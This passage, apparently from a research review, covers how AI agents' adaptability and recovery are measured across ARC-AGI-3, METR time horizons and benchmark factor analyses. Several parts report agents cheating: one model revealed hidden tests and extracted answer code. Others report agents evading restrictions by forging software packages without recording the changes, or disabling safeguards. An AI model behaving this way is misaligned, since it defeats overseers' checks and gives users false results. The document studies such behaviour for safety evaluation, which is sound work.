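Selecting successes causes the opposite error. *SWE-rebench* (2025) warns that reporting only an agent's best run exaggerates its ability. In *CAE-Bench*, GPT-6.1 Sol got full marks on every public case in 22 tasks but averaged 66.97 on their held-out cases. Some drop was likely even if the public and held-out cases were equally hard, because a program can succeed on all the public ones partly by luck.

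A faulty grader can reject correct work every time, so more runs will not reveal that a test is broken. A tester also needs evidence that the environment can be solved without a shortcut, as AGNI requires.

### Worst cases and average rates

A search can show that an agent fails badly in some environment, but it can't show how often the agent fails in general. Huang and colleagues reran their agents on five fixed environments and found failure rates from 22.2% for Kimi K3 to 94.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. They chose these environments because the agents' results on them differed widely, so the figures don't estimate how often either model fails in ordinary use. Estimating an average rate requires a random sample of the jobs people give the agent.

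For questions about dangerous behaviour, a confirmed worst case is usually more relevant than an average rate, provided the tester can estimate how often the situation arises. Suppose an agent disables a safeguard in 80% of runs when it meets a certain obstacle, and the obstacle occurs in one job in 10,000. The agent then disables the safeguard in 0.008% of all jobs. A random sample of 1,000 jobs would have only an 8% chance of including such an incident, but a million jobs would produce about 80. If an attacker can create the obstacle deliberately, its natural frequency no longer matters much.

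The search also has to target the right outcome. PAIRED and ProbeAgent search for tasks that agents fail, which is useful for improving them. But when the concern is that an agent will get past restrictions, failure at an obstacle can be the safe result. Dan and colleagues saw unsafe results after they closed the network. Some agents that couldn't download a fix altered stored copies of software packages or served a forged version. Neither action appeared in the project's record of changes. A safety tester would reward the generator for finding obstacles that lead to actions like these.

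## Unfamiliar interactive worlds without instructions

Most of the tests described so far tell the agent what to achieve and take place in familiar surroundings, such as a command line, where the agent may know a remedy from its training. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, removes as much of this help as possible. It consists of 135 small games, and players have to work out each game's rules and goal by playing it.

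### How a game works

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action per turn. Depending on the game, the action can be one of five keys, an undo, or a click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones add new rules or combine old ones. In the prompt, models are told only that they are playing a game and should win.

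According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers assumed only very basic knowledge, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also had to make each game different from the rest. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

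One of the games, cd82, involves a container, some paint and a target pattern in the top-left corner. A player who tries the keys will find that one turns the container and another applies paint. The player then has to infer that the container's orientation determines which side gets painted, and guess that the goal is to reproduce the pattern. The plan is then to turn the container before painting it. No leading model had got past the first of the game's six levels on the official leaderboard by late July, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), though GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with a harness that retained its reasoning.

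### Scoring by number of actions

An agent could eventually complete many levels by trying everything, so the score depends on how many actions it uses. For each completed level,

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)²

where *a* is the agent's number of actions and *h* is the median number among people who completed the level. Reasoning between actions costs nothing. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, because the later levels require more understanding.

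Suppose the median person needs 20 actions for every level of a six-level game, and an agent gets stuck on level 4.

| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 25 | 0.64 | 3 | 1.92 |
| 4 to 6 | not completed | 0 | 15 in total | 0 |

The game score is 3.42 ÷ 21, or about 16%. If the agent had completed all six levels with 40 actions each, it would have scored 25%. A low score can therefore come from an agent that solves every level slowly or from one that solves a few levels quickly. ARC Prize stops an agent on a level once it has used five times the human number of actions. A level completed just before that limit earns 4%.

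### What the human results mean

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the study behind the human figures, in which 458 members of the public played the games in person at a test centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game and got no more information than the models. They earned about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. This was a condition for including a game, and the organisers tried out 414 candidates to arrive at the final set. However, people succeeded in 42% of their attempts on the 25 public games (145 of 342). All ten people who tried r11l solved it, as did 8 of the 11 who tried cd82, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35.

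The 42% probably understates what people can do, because many gave up early. Across all candidate games, the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 of the 20 minutes allowed, and the $5 bonus gave people a reason to abandon a hard game for an easier one.

The human baseline also includes only people who completed the level, not those who got stuck. On the last level of bp35, that group is very small and capable. An agent that matches the baseline on every level therefore does considerably better than the average participant.

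### From 0.50% to 62.7%

At the March release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any model on the hidden games, 0.50%. That score is partly due to a rule change. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.25% for the same model, when the baseline was the second-best person instead of the median. Either score means the model made almost no progress, since an agent that completed only the tutorial level of every six-level game, at the median person's speed, would score 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%.

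The best score on the standard harness rose quickly after that. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% (Alberto, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

These scores aren't strictly comparable. Around the time it tested Opus 4.8, the foundation changed the standard prompt to encourage models to carry notes from turn to turn. It did not retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Those models could already pass their replies on to the next turn, but their prompt didn't mention using the replies for notes, which may have lowered their scores. The prompt change can't explain the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, which came after it.

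Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could train models on large numbers of similar synthetic games, as may have happened with the static puzzles. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but it could still become good at this kind of game through practice. If such practice explains much of the rise, Astra's score is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar payroll system.

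### What the replays show

ARC Prize records every action and, where possible, the model's reasoning. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. AI coding agents compared the reasoning with a written solution for each game, and a person checked the findings.

The most common failure was to notice an effect without working out what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth action that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero. Singh and colleagues found a similar failure on the command line, where Grok-4.20 often recognised that something was wrong without finding the cause.

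A run of the game ka59 is a closer example of a plan that stops working. Opus 4.7 wrongly believed that a click teleported its character, but the first level was forgiving enough that it still finished in 37 actions. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered. Its early success had made a false belief look true, much as outdated records of success mislead agents when a familiar service changes.

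GPT-5.5 tended to fail in the opposite way from Opus 4.7, which committed to a wrong theory too early. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but did not commit to it, and kept returning to explanations based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The two models scored about equally poorly, but their problems call for different remedies. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so the foundation studied it in a separate mode that asked for more explanation, where it may have played differently.

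ARC Prize blames some failures on analogies with well-known games, but successful players use analogies too. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played. Comparisons with something outside the game came up in 26% of 144 successful human runs and 22% of 119 successful model runs. One person thought an object in bp35 was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried to use it, and dropped the idea when it didn't work. Good players may differ from bad ones in how readily they give up an analogy that fails.

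Liu and colleagues also counted how often players corrected false beliefs about the rules. People corrected 11 of 15, or 73%, and models in successful runs corrected 451 of 593, or 76%. These recovery rates are a poor basis for comparing people with models. With only 15 cases, the 95% confidence interval for people runs from about 48% to 89%. People probably held many more false beliefs than they mentioned, whereas models often write theirs down. The larger problem is that all of these runs ended in success, so the count omits any false belief that made a player lose, as in ka59.

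Astra's replays look very different from those of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. ARC Prize found that Astra kept unusually compact notes in a shorthand it made up as it played. One note, "retract10 to2", recorded a planned change to a mechanism of colour 10. Others listed the coordinates of each control, or the player's position and direction on a given turn. When Astra could also run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards, these included a route planner, a model of the moving patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened. Making this comparison gives an agent a good chance of noticing false assumptions.

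Astra was also efficient. In a run with a harness that preserved its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. It now reports that leading models, once they understand a game, generally play about as efficiently as people. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because it could reason at length before each action without penalty, and the people were paid to solve games but not to save moves.

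### A test that changes the rules

ARC-AGI-3 uses how well an agent plays to measure what it has learned. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) separates learning from performance. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds. An agent first explores a world with no goal or reward, and can restart it any number of times. It then takes a test in a modified version of that world.

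The 129 tasks are of three kinds. In one, the agent fills in hidden parts of a scene. In another, it plans a sequence of actions that produces a given arrangement. In the third, change detection, one of the world's rules changes and the agent must report when events first stop following the old rules. Warrier and colleagues compare this to noticing that somebody has moved the knives to a different kitchen drawer.

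The 517 human participants did substantially better than five leading models. Warrier and colleagues attribute this to differences in how people and models explore and update their beliefs. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose so fast in 2026 that a result from 2025 is weak evidence about whether the gap still exists.

Change detection measures only the first stage of adapting, noticing the change, because the agent has to report the change but not get past it. The other tests in this section measure this stage together with the later ones. The agent also knows before it explores which kind of test will follow. As with the warning in ToolMaze, this makes the change less unexpected and probably easier to notice.

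### How much these worlds say about obstacles

The best argument for tests like ARC-AGI-3 is that they measure exploration, which static puzzles do not. A player has to decide which action will be informative, and a poor choice sets the player back. Because the games require so little prior knowledge, it is also hard to attribute success to recalling a familiar solution. The tests are therefore relevant to obstacles nobody has written about, which are the ones that worry safety researchers most.

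ARC Prize argued in its analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 that agents facing unfamiliar websites and internal tools will often fail in the same ways as in the games. This is plausible, but the replays alone can't confirm it, because agents in real systems can usually draw on a great deal of knowledge that the games are designed to make useless. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 but completed 74.5% of the changed ET-eval tasks in the study by Singh and colleagues, so its ARC-AGI-3 score was a poor guide to whether it could get past obstacles on those tasks.

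The games partly measure whether players can discover the goal, which isn't adaptability in the sense used here. An agent that can't save a file because the directory is read-only already knows its goal, and an agent pursuing a harmful course of action usually would too. A low score may therefore reflect a weakness that matters little for dangerous autonomy.

The foundation cautions that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and don't represent the complexity of the real world. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one failure is conclusive, whereas a failure in a real system may be temporary, and the agent has to decide whether to try again. Every level also has a solution, so an agent never has to recognise that it should stop. Mistakes have no consequences beyond wasted actions or a lost level.

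The most important omission for measuring adaptation is that the games never change a rule after a plan based on it has worked. New levels add rules, but whatever the player has correctly learned stays true. The player in ka59 got into trouble because its belief had been false from the start, whereas LePine's students had learned the right rule before the experimenter replaced it.

A tester could add such a change to ARC-AGI-3 by letting an agent complete several levels, altering one rule without notice, and counting how many more actions the agent then needs than people who face the same change. This should be possible in the public games, because Liu and colleagues have added code to them that records when each rule takes effect.

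## Success on long tasks and what it says about recovery

An agent can also meet obstacles that nobody planted deliberately. While working for hours on a piece of software, it may misread a message, choose an unsuitable library or break something that used to work, and it will finish only if it notices and repairs the problem. The length of task an agent can complete might therefore measure adaptability without injected faults or invented games.

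METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has published measurements of this length, called the time horizon, since 2025. AI developers and forecasters follow these measurements closely.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, for example, takes a skilled person nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes.

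1. Professionals attempt each task in the same environment as the agents. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the length is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes.
2. The agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

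The curve can be written as

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls with length. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, which corresponds to a *β* of about 1. The curve then gives the model a 20% chance on a task of just under four hours.

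A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish much faster, so a task that takes a person two hours may take an agent only a few minutes.

The human times are also biased, because they leave out people who failed. In the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, co-author Rein accepts that a competent person's failure is evidence that a task is difficult, but says METR would need more attempts per task to use that evidence. Many people also gave up for reasons that had little to do with the task, since METR's payments encouraged them to move on to easier work. The people who succeeded were skilled but new to the work, and on a few problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

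### Current values and the ceiling of the task suite

Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a list of limitations published by METR, one of the method's main authors writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The intervals widened as agents caught up with the tests. To establish that an agent has a horizon of 20 hours, METR needs many tasks of about that length, some of which the agent fails. It had few such tasks, and many of their lengths were estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the enlarged suite METR used in 2026 had 228 tasks, and that 29% of the lengths were based on an expert's estimate. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion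 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, it warned there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents new measurements that METR released in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The original study found a doubling time of about seven months.

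Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite also has much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Unlike most of the older tasks, open-ended tasks test whether an agent can recover when no failed test or error message shows that its plan isn't working.

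### What a horizon implies for longer tasks

METR uses horizons when assessing dangerous autonomy. In late 2025, it estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It cited this estimate when judging that the model was a low-risk improvement with respect to automated AI research and rogue replication, in which an AI system copies itself and runs outside human control. Either would presumably take a skilled person much longer than three hours, so the shape of the curve far beyond the horizon matters.

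*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simpler curve. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The table compares this curve with METR's when *β* is 1.

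| Length of task | METR's curve, *β* = 1 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 80% | 84% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 20% | 6% |
| Fifteen times the horizon | 6% | 0.003% |

Ord judges that the two curves fit METR's data about equally well, though he did not run a formal comparison. They are close up to the horizon, where most of the data are, but diverge widely beyond it. A 40-hour project is about 15 times as long as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon. On one curve the model would succeed about once in 16 attempts, and on the other about once in 33,000. Someone who ran a hundred copies would probably get at least one success on the first curve and almost certainly none on the second.

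Ord also takes the constant failure rate as indirect evidence that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. He contrasts them with the people METR timed, who succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour ones. If their failure rate were constant, they would succeed on only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks. (Ord gives 6.25%, which seems to be a slip, because going from 1.5 to 12 hours takes three doublings and each doubling squares the success rate.) People may do better on long tasks because they correct their mistakes.

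But Ord also offers a more mundane explanation, that the human data mix people of different ability. Suppose half of them had a half-life of 20 minutes and the other half ten hours. The group would succeed 47% of the time on 1.5-hour tasks and 22% on 12-hour tasks, close to what METR observed, even though no one got better at avoiding or repairing failures as a task went on.

### Two agents with the same horizon

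A constant failure rate doesn't show that an agent recovers badly, because good recovery can produce the same curve. Suppose that at each step of a task, an agent meets an obstacle with probability *e* and gets past it with probability *r*. An obstacle that it doesn't get past ends the task. The agent fails at a given step with probability *e*(1 − *r*), so its chance of completing *n* steps is

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*

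Two agents that differ greatly in their ability to recover can have the same success rate at every task length. A careful agent might plan so well that it meets an obstacle on only 2% of steps, but never recover from one. A resourceful agent might meet obstacles on 20% of steps and get past 90% of them. Both fail on 2% of steps, so both complete a 34-step task about half the time and have an 80% horizon of about 11 steps.

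Now suppose that they move to a less orderly system, which adds 10 percentage points to each agent's chance of meeting an obstacle.

| | Careful agent | Resourceful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an obstacle, before and after | 2% → 12% | 20% → 30% |
| Chance of recovery | 0% | 90% |
| Chance of failure per step | 2% → 12% | 2% → 3% |
| Success over 34 steps | 50% → 1% | 50% → 36% |
| 50% horizon in steps | 34 → 5 | 34 → 23 |

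The time horizon alone isn't enough to predict which agent will cope with the new system. If somebody added a few safeguards to stop the agents, nearly all the careful agent's attempts would fail, but the resourceful agent would still succeed more than a third of the time.

This result assumes that the new system adds the same amount to each agent's chance of meeting an obstacle. If it doubled each agent's chance instead, both agents would fail on 4% of steps and complete 25% of the tasks. Adding the same amount seems the better assumption for safeguards that every agent meets whatever its plan, while doubling may suit a system that only makes each agent's usual problems more frequent.

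A tester could use the same idea to measure recovery. If injecting obstacles raises the chance of meeting one by a known amount *d*, and the failure rate per step rises from *q*₁ to *q*₂, then

*r* = 1 − (*q*₂ − *q*₁) ÷ *d*

For the resourceful agent, this gives 1 − (0.03 − 0.02) ÷ 0.1 = 0.9. The tester would have to run the same long tasks with and without the injected obstacles, and the estimate would apply only to obstacles of similar difficulty.

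### Failure is not a lottery at every step

The formula treats each step as an independent draw, but real agents don't fit that assumption very closely. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third and always fails on about a third. If each run were a coin toss, six runs of the same task would all agree only 3% of the time. Across all the agents and tasks that Nguyen and Fithian examined, repeated runs agreed completely in 83% of cases, while a model that assumed independent runs predicted about 60%.

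An agent with a 90% recovery rate might nearly always get past nine out of ten kinds of obstacle and almost never get past the tenth. This would benefit a defender who finds the tenth kind, since retrying would not help the agent much.

Human working time is also an uneven guide to how many obstacles a task contains. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from which agents solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. With a constant failure rate, by contrast, an agent that solved 95% of two-minute tasks would solve only 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, of 30-minute ones. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty could level off again among the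 much longer tasks that METR has started to use.

### What agents did in the runs they failed

Reading the runs gives more direct evidence about recovery. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth of time horizons partly to models' greater ability to adapt to mistakes. In one run, an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet put code in the wrong place, failed several times to fix it with a text-editing command, and finally rewrote the whole file. In a similar task, an earlier version of GPT-4 misplaced a backslash, failed repeatedly to fix it, and gave up.

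Kwa and colleagues also sorted a sample of failed runs by cause.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (November 2023) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

They read the fall from 12 to 2 in the first row as evidence that models have become better at adapting. It does suggest that o1 seldom got stuck in a loop. But early abandonment doubled, and that can also be a failure to adapt. Together, the first two causes account for 20 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 18 of o1's 32, a much smaller improvement.

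The comparison has other weaknesses. The table omits successful runs, so nobody can calculate a recovery rate from it. o1 failed on harder tasks than GPT-4 did because it had solved the easier ones. o1 also ran in a different harness, which proposed six possible actions at each step and had the model score them before choosing one. This harness may prevent loops by itself.

In these runs, agents recovered mostly from their own mistakes, because METR's tasks contain few of the obstacles that earlier tests were built around. The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, and few tasks can be ruined by a single mistake. An agent could therefore have a long time horizon without ever having dealt with a login that stopped working halfway through a task.

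Some of the runs show how agents respond when the environment contradicts an assumption. In one task, agents could read a guide to an unfamiliar programming interface, but they typically guessed how the interface worked and opened the guide only after an error. In another, they had to open a file in an unknown encoding. They tried one encoding after another, and Kwa and colleagues never saw an agent run the standard command that identifies the right one. These agents noticed the failure but made little effort to diagnose it. Many still completed the task, so their trial and error counts as success in the time horizon.

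### Messy tasks

If a lack of adaptability limits agents, they should do especially badly on tasks that are likely to upset a plan. To test something close to this, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness" factors that make real work different from a tidy test. Several of them bear on recovery:

- The environment changes even if the agent does nothing.
- The agent can easily make a mistake that it can't undo.
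- The agent can't easily return to the starting point.
- An opponent exploits the agent's errors.
- The agent has difficulty telling whether its own actions caused an effect.
- The situation is novel.

Two contractors and a researcher marked which messiness factors each of the longer tasks had. With each additional factor, the success rate was about 8% lower than task length would predict, so an expected 50% would become about 46%. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not explain. Agents improved about equally fast on the messier and the tidier tasks, which is evidence that progress has not been limited to tidy ones.

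However, the tasks were not very messy. They had an average of 3.2 messiness factors, and none had more than 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues would give a task such as writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. The researchers had also chosen factors they expected to cause problems for the models of the time. And a total score can't show whether agents' performance was hurt by changing environments in particular or by something unrelated to obstacles, such as vague instructions.

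One small experiment made a task messier by giving meaningless names to the files and folders in which the agent had to find a fact. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that phrase, found nothing because the file said "ARA report", and guessed. The changed instructions left the name out, so o1 searched more widely. The rise could be partly luck, since there were only about a hundred runs in total. But o1 clearly failed to adapt in the original version, even though that version looked tidier.

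A 2026 analysis looked for features that make a task harder for agents than its length suggests. GPT-5.4 inspected METR's longer tasks from inside their environments and rated them on about 25 factors. The analysis compared these ratings with how much better or worse four recent models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) did than their time-horizon curves predicted. The only statistically significant factor was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, and it was barely significant, on just one of three measures.

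The factor most relevant to adaptability was whether an agent would likely have to discard a partly working solution and start again with a different approach. The null result is only weak evidence that changing plans is no longer a particular difficulty for these models, because the margins of error were wide, the ratings came from a language model without access to reference solutions, and some of the factors were vague.

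If a task forces people to abandon their first approach, they take longer, so METR records it as a longer task. A comparison that adjusts for length therefore removes much of the effect it is meant to measure. It can show only whether a change of plan hinders agents more than it hinders people. The same problem affects the messiness results, since messier tasks also tend to be longer.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures published by OpenAI and Google, that agents doing ordinary work inside those companies can handle much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of the chart implies. More frequent obstacles could explain the difference, as they do for the careful agent in the formula, but so could unclear goals or a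 lack of background knowledge about a project.

### When cheating decides the score

METR's runs also contain a kind of recovery, cheating, that the standard score counts as failure. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, the model revealed the hidden tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer.

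The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which explains the very wide interval in the second row. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

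Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the horizon is meant to predict how much useful work an agent can do. A user who asks for a working program gets nothing of value from an agent that has merely found the expected answers. The method can still underestimate an agent, because some agents may cheat on tasks they could have solved honestly.

Researchers studying dangerous autonomy need to describe the same run differently. The task was hard, the designers had closed off the easy routes, and the agent found a route they had not foreseen. This is evidence that the agent is both able and willing to get past restrictions. The standard method gives a zero both to an agent that gives up and to one that breaks into the answer key. If a new model switched from honest solutions to forbidden ones, its horizon would fall, and it would look less capable even though it had become more worrying.

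Counting every cheat as a success would also measure adaptability poorly. A model may take a shortcut as soon as it sees one, without meeting any obstacle. A bug in a test environment may also be much easier to exploit than a real security system. METR adds that the amount of cheating can depend on the prompts and the exact task wording, so a model's cheating rate in one suite may not carry over to another.

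A tester could report three rates for each length of task: honest successes, successes by forbidden means, and failures. This would avoid having to choose whether to count a success by forbidden means as a success or a failure. The rate of honest successes would show how much work a user could delegate, and adding the rate of forbidden successes would show how often the agent reached the result by any means. The tester should also record what happened just before the agent broke the rules, since this is an unsafe recovery only if the agent had tried a permitted route and found it blocked.

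## Whether abstraction scores go with recovery from obstacles

A puzzle score could predict how well an agent recovers from obstacles, even though the puzzles contain none, if both depend on the same general ability. Researchers have looked for such an ability by testing how closely many models' scores correlate across many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a high median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks.

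### How much one factor explains

Researchers summarise many correlations at once with factor analysis or the closely related principal component analysis, which they use to find a few underlying quantities that would account for the pattern of scores. Across a large set of models, the first component would explain little more than a tenth of the variation in scores on ten benchmarks if the benchmarks were unrelated, and all of it if they measured the same thing perfectly.

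Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took scores from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, which tests every model in the same way. (This is not the Zhu who led the ToolMaze study.) *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used the same source. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores on older tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. *Messier* (2026) covers only agent benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a mixture of agent and other benchmarks.

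| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *Messier* | 162 to 169 | 9 to 28 | 55% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |

Some of the spread comes from how the analysts handled missing scores and repeated models. *Messier* gives a model the average rank on any benchmark it hasn't taken, which weakens the correlations. Zhu counts the same model at different effort settings as separate entries. Counting each model once raises the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 90.2%.

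Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models, each with two harnesses, on 54 benchmarks and also found that one factor explains most of the variation. Three representative tasks from a benchmark were usually enough to reproduce its ranking of the 16 combinations of model and harness, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. The correlation was only 0.75 for CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark with more varied tasks.

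### Where agentic tests and puzzles fall

A benchmark's loading on a factor is the weight that factor has in explaining the benchmark's scores. Four of Zhu's benchmarks involve professional work or using tools over many steps. When Zhu removed the effect of release date and extracted three factors, these four loaded mainly on the same one. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, had a loading of 1.01, and the other three ranged from 0.50 to 0.84. The remaining eight benchmarks had an average loading of 0.32 on that factor.

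This looks like a separate agentic ability, but the standard rule for choosing the number of factors supported only one factor. Two of the three pairs of factors were also correlated at about 0.7. Zhu then tried to predict each of the four benchmarks from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors lost this advantage with prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well.

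In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component gives high weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of video understanding, visual physics and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. The component is only borderline significant, but it suggests that a model can be better at acting than its general score implies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which underlies Epoch AI's capability index, likewise warns that a model may be better than another in one domain but worse in a different one.

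None of these results includes a loading for the ARC-AGI puzzles. Zhu's twelve benchmarks include no abstraction puzzles, and the "ARC" in Krakauer's data is an unrelated set of school science questions. Epoch AI's lists of the benchmarks with the largest weights don't include ARC-AGI. A factor analysis that included the puzzles and allowed several factors might place them on a different factor from the agentic tests, but the result would depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions if few models had scores on both.

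Agentic tests are also a poor substitute for recovery tests, because an agent can pass many of them without meeting an obstacle. A comparison of puzzle scores with results from recovery tests such as ToolMaze and AGNI is therefore missing.

### One matched model

GPT-5.5 took both of these recovery tests and has a score on ARC-AGI-3.

| Test of GPT-5.5 | Score | Share of its score without the obstacle |
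|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.43% | – |
| AGNI, changed ET-eval tasks | 74.5% | 77% |
| AGNI, changed TB-Lite tasks | 71.7% | 77% |
| AGNI, changed TB-2 tasks | 79.7% | 90% |
| ToolMaze, average over four fault types | 31.2% | 45% |
| ToolMaze, the same with a warning | 43.6% | 61% |

One model is too few to calculate a correlation. The table does show that how well GPT-5.5 recovers depends heavily on the test, since it kept at least 77% of its successes in AGNI but less than half in ToolMaze without a warning. Half of ToolMaze's faults are wrong answers that look normal, while AGNI's changes often produce an error message.

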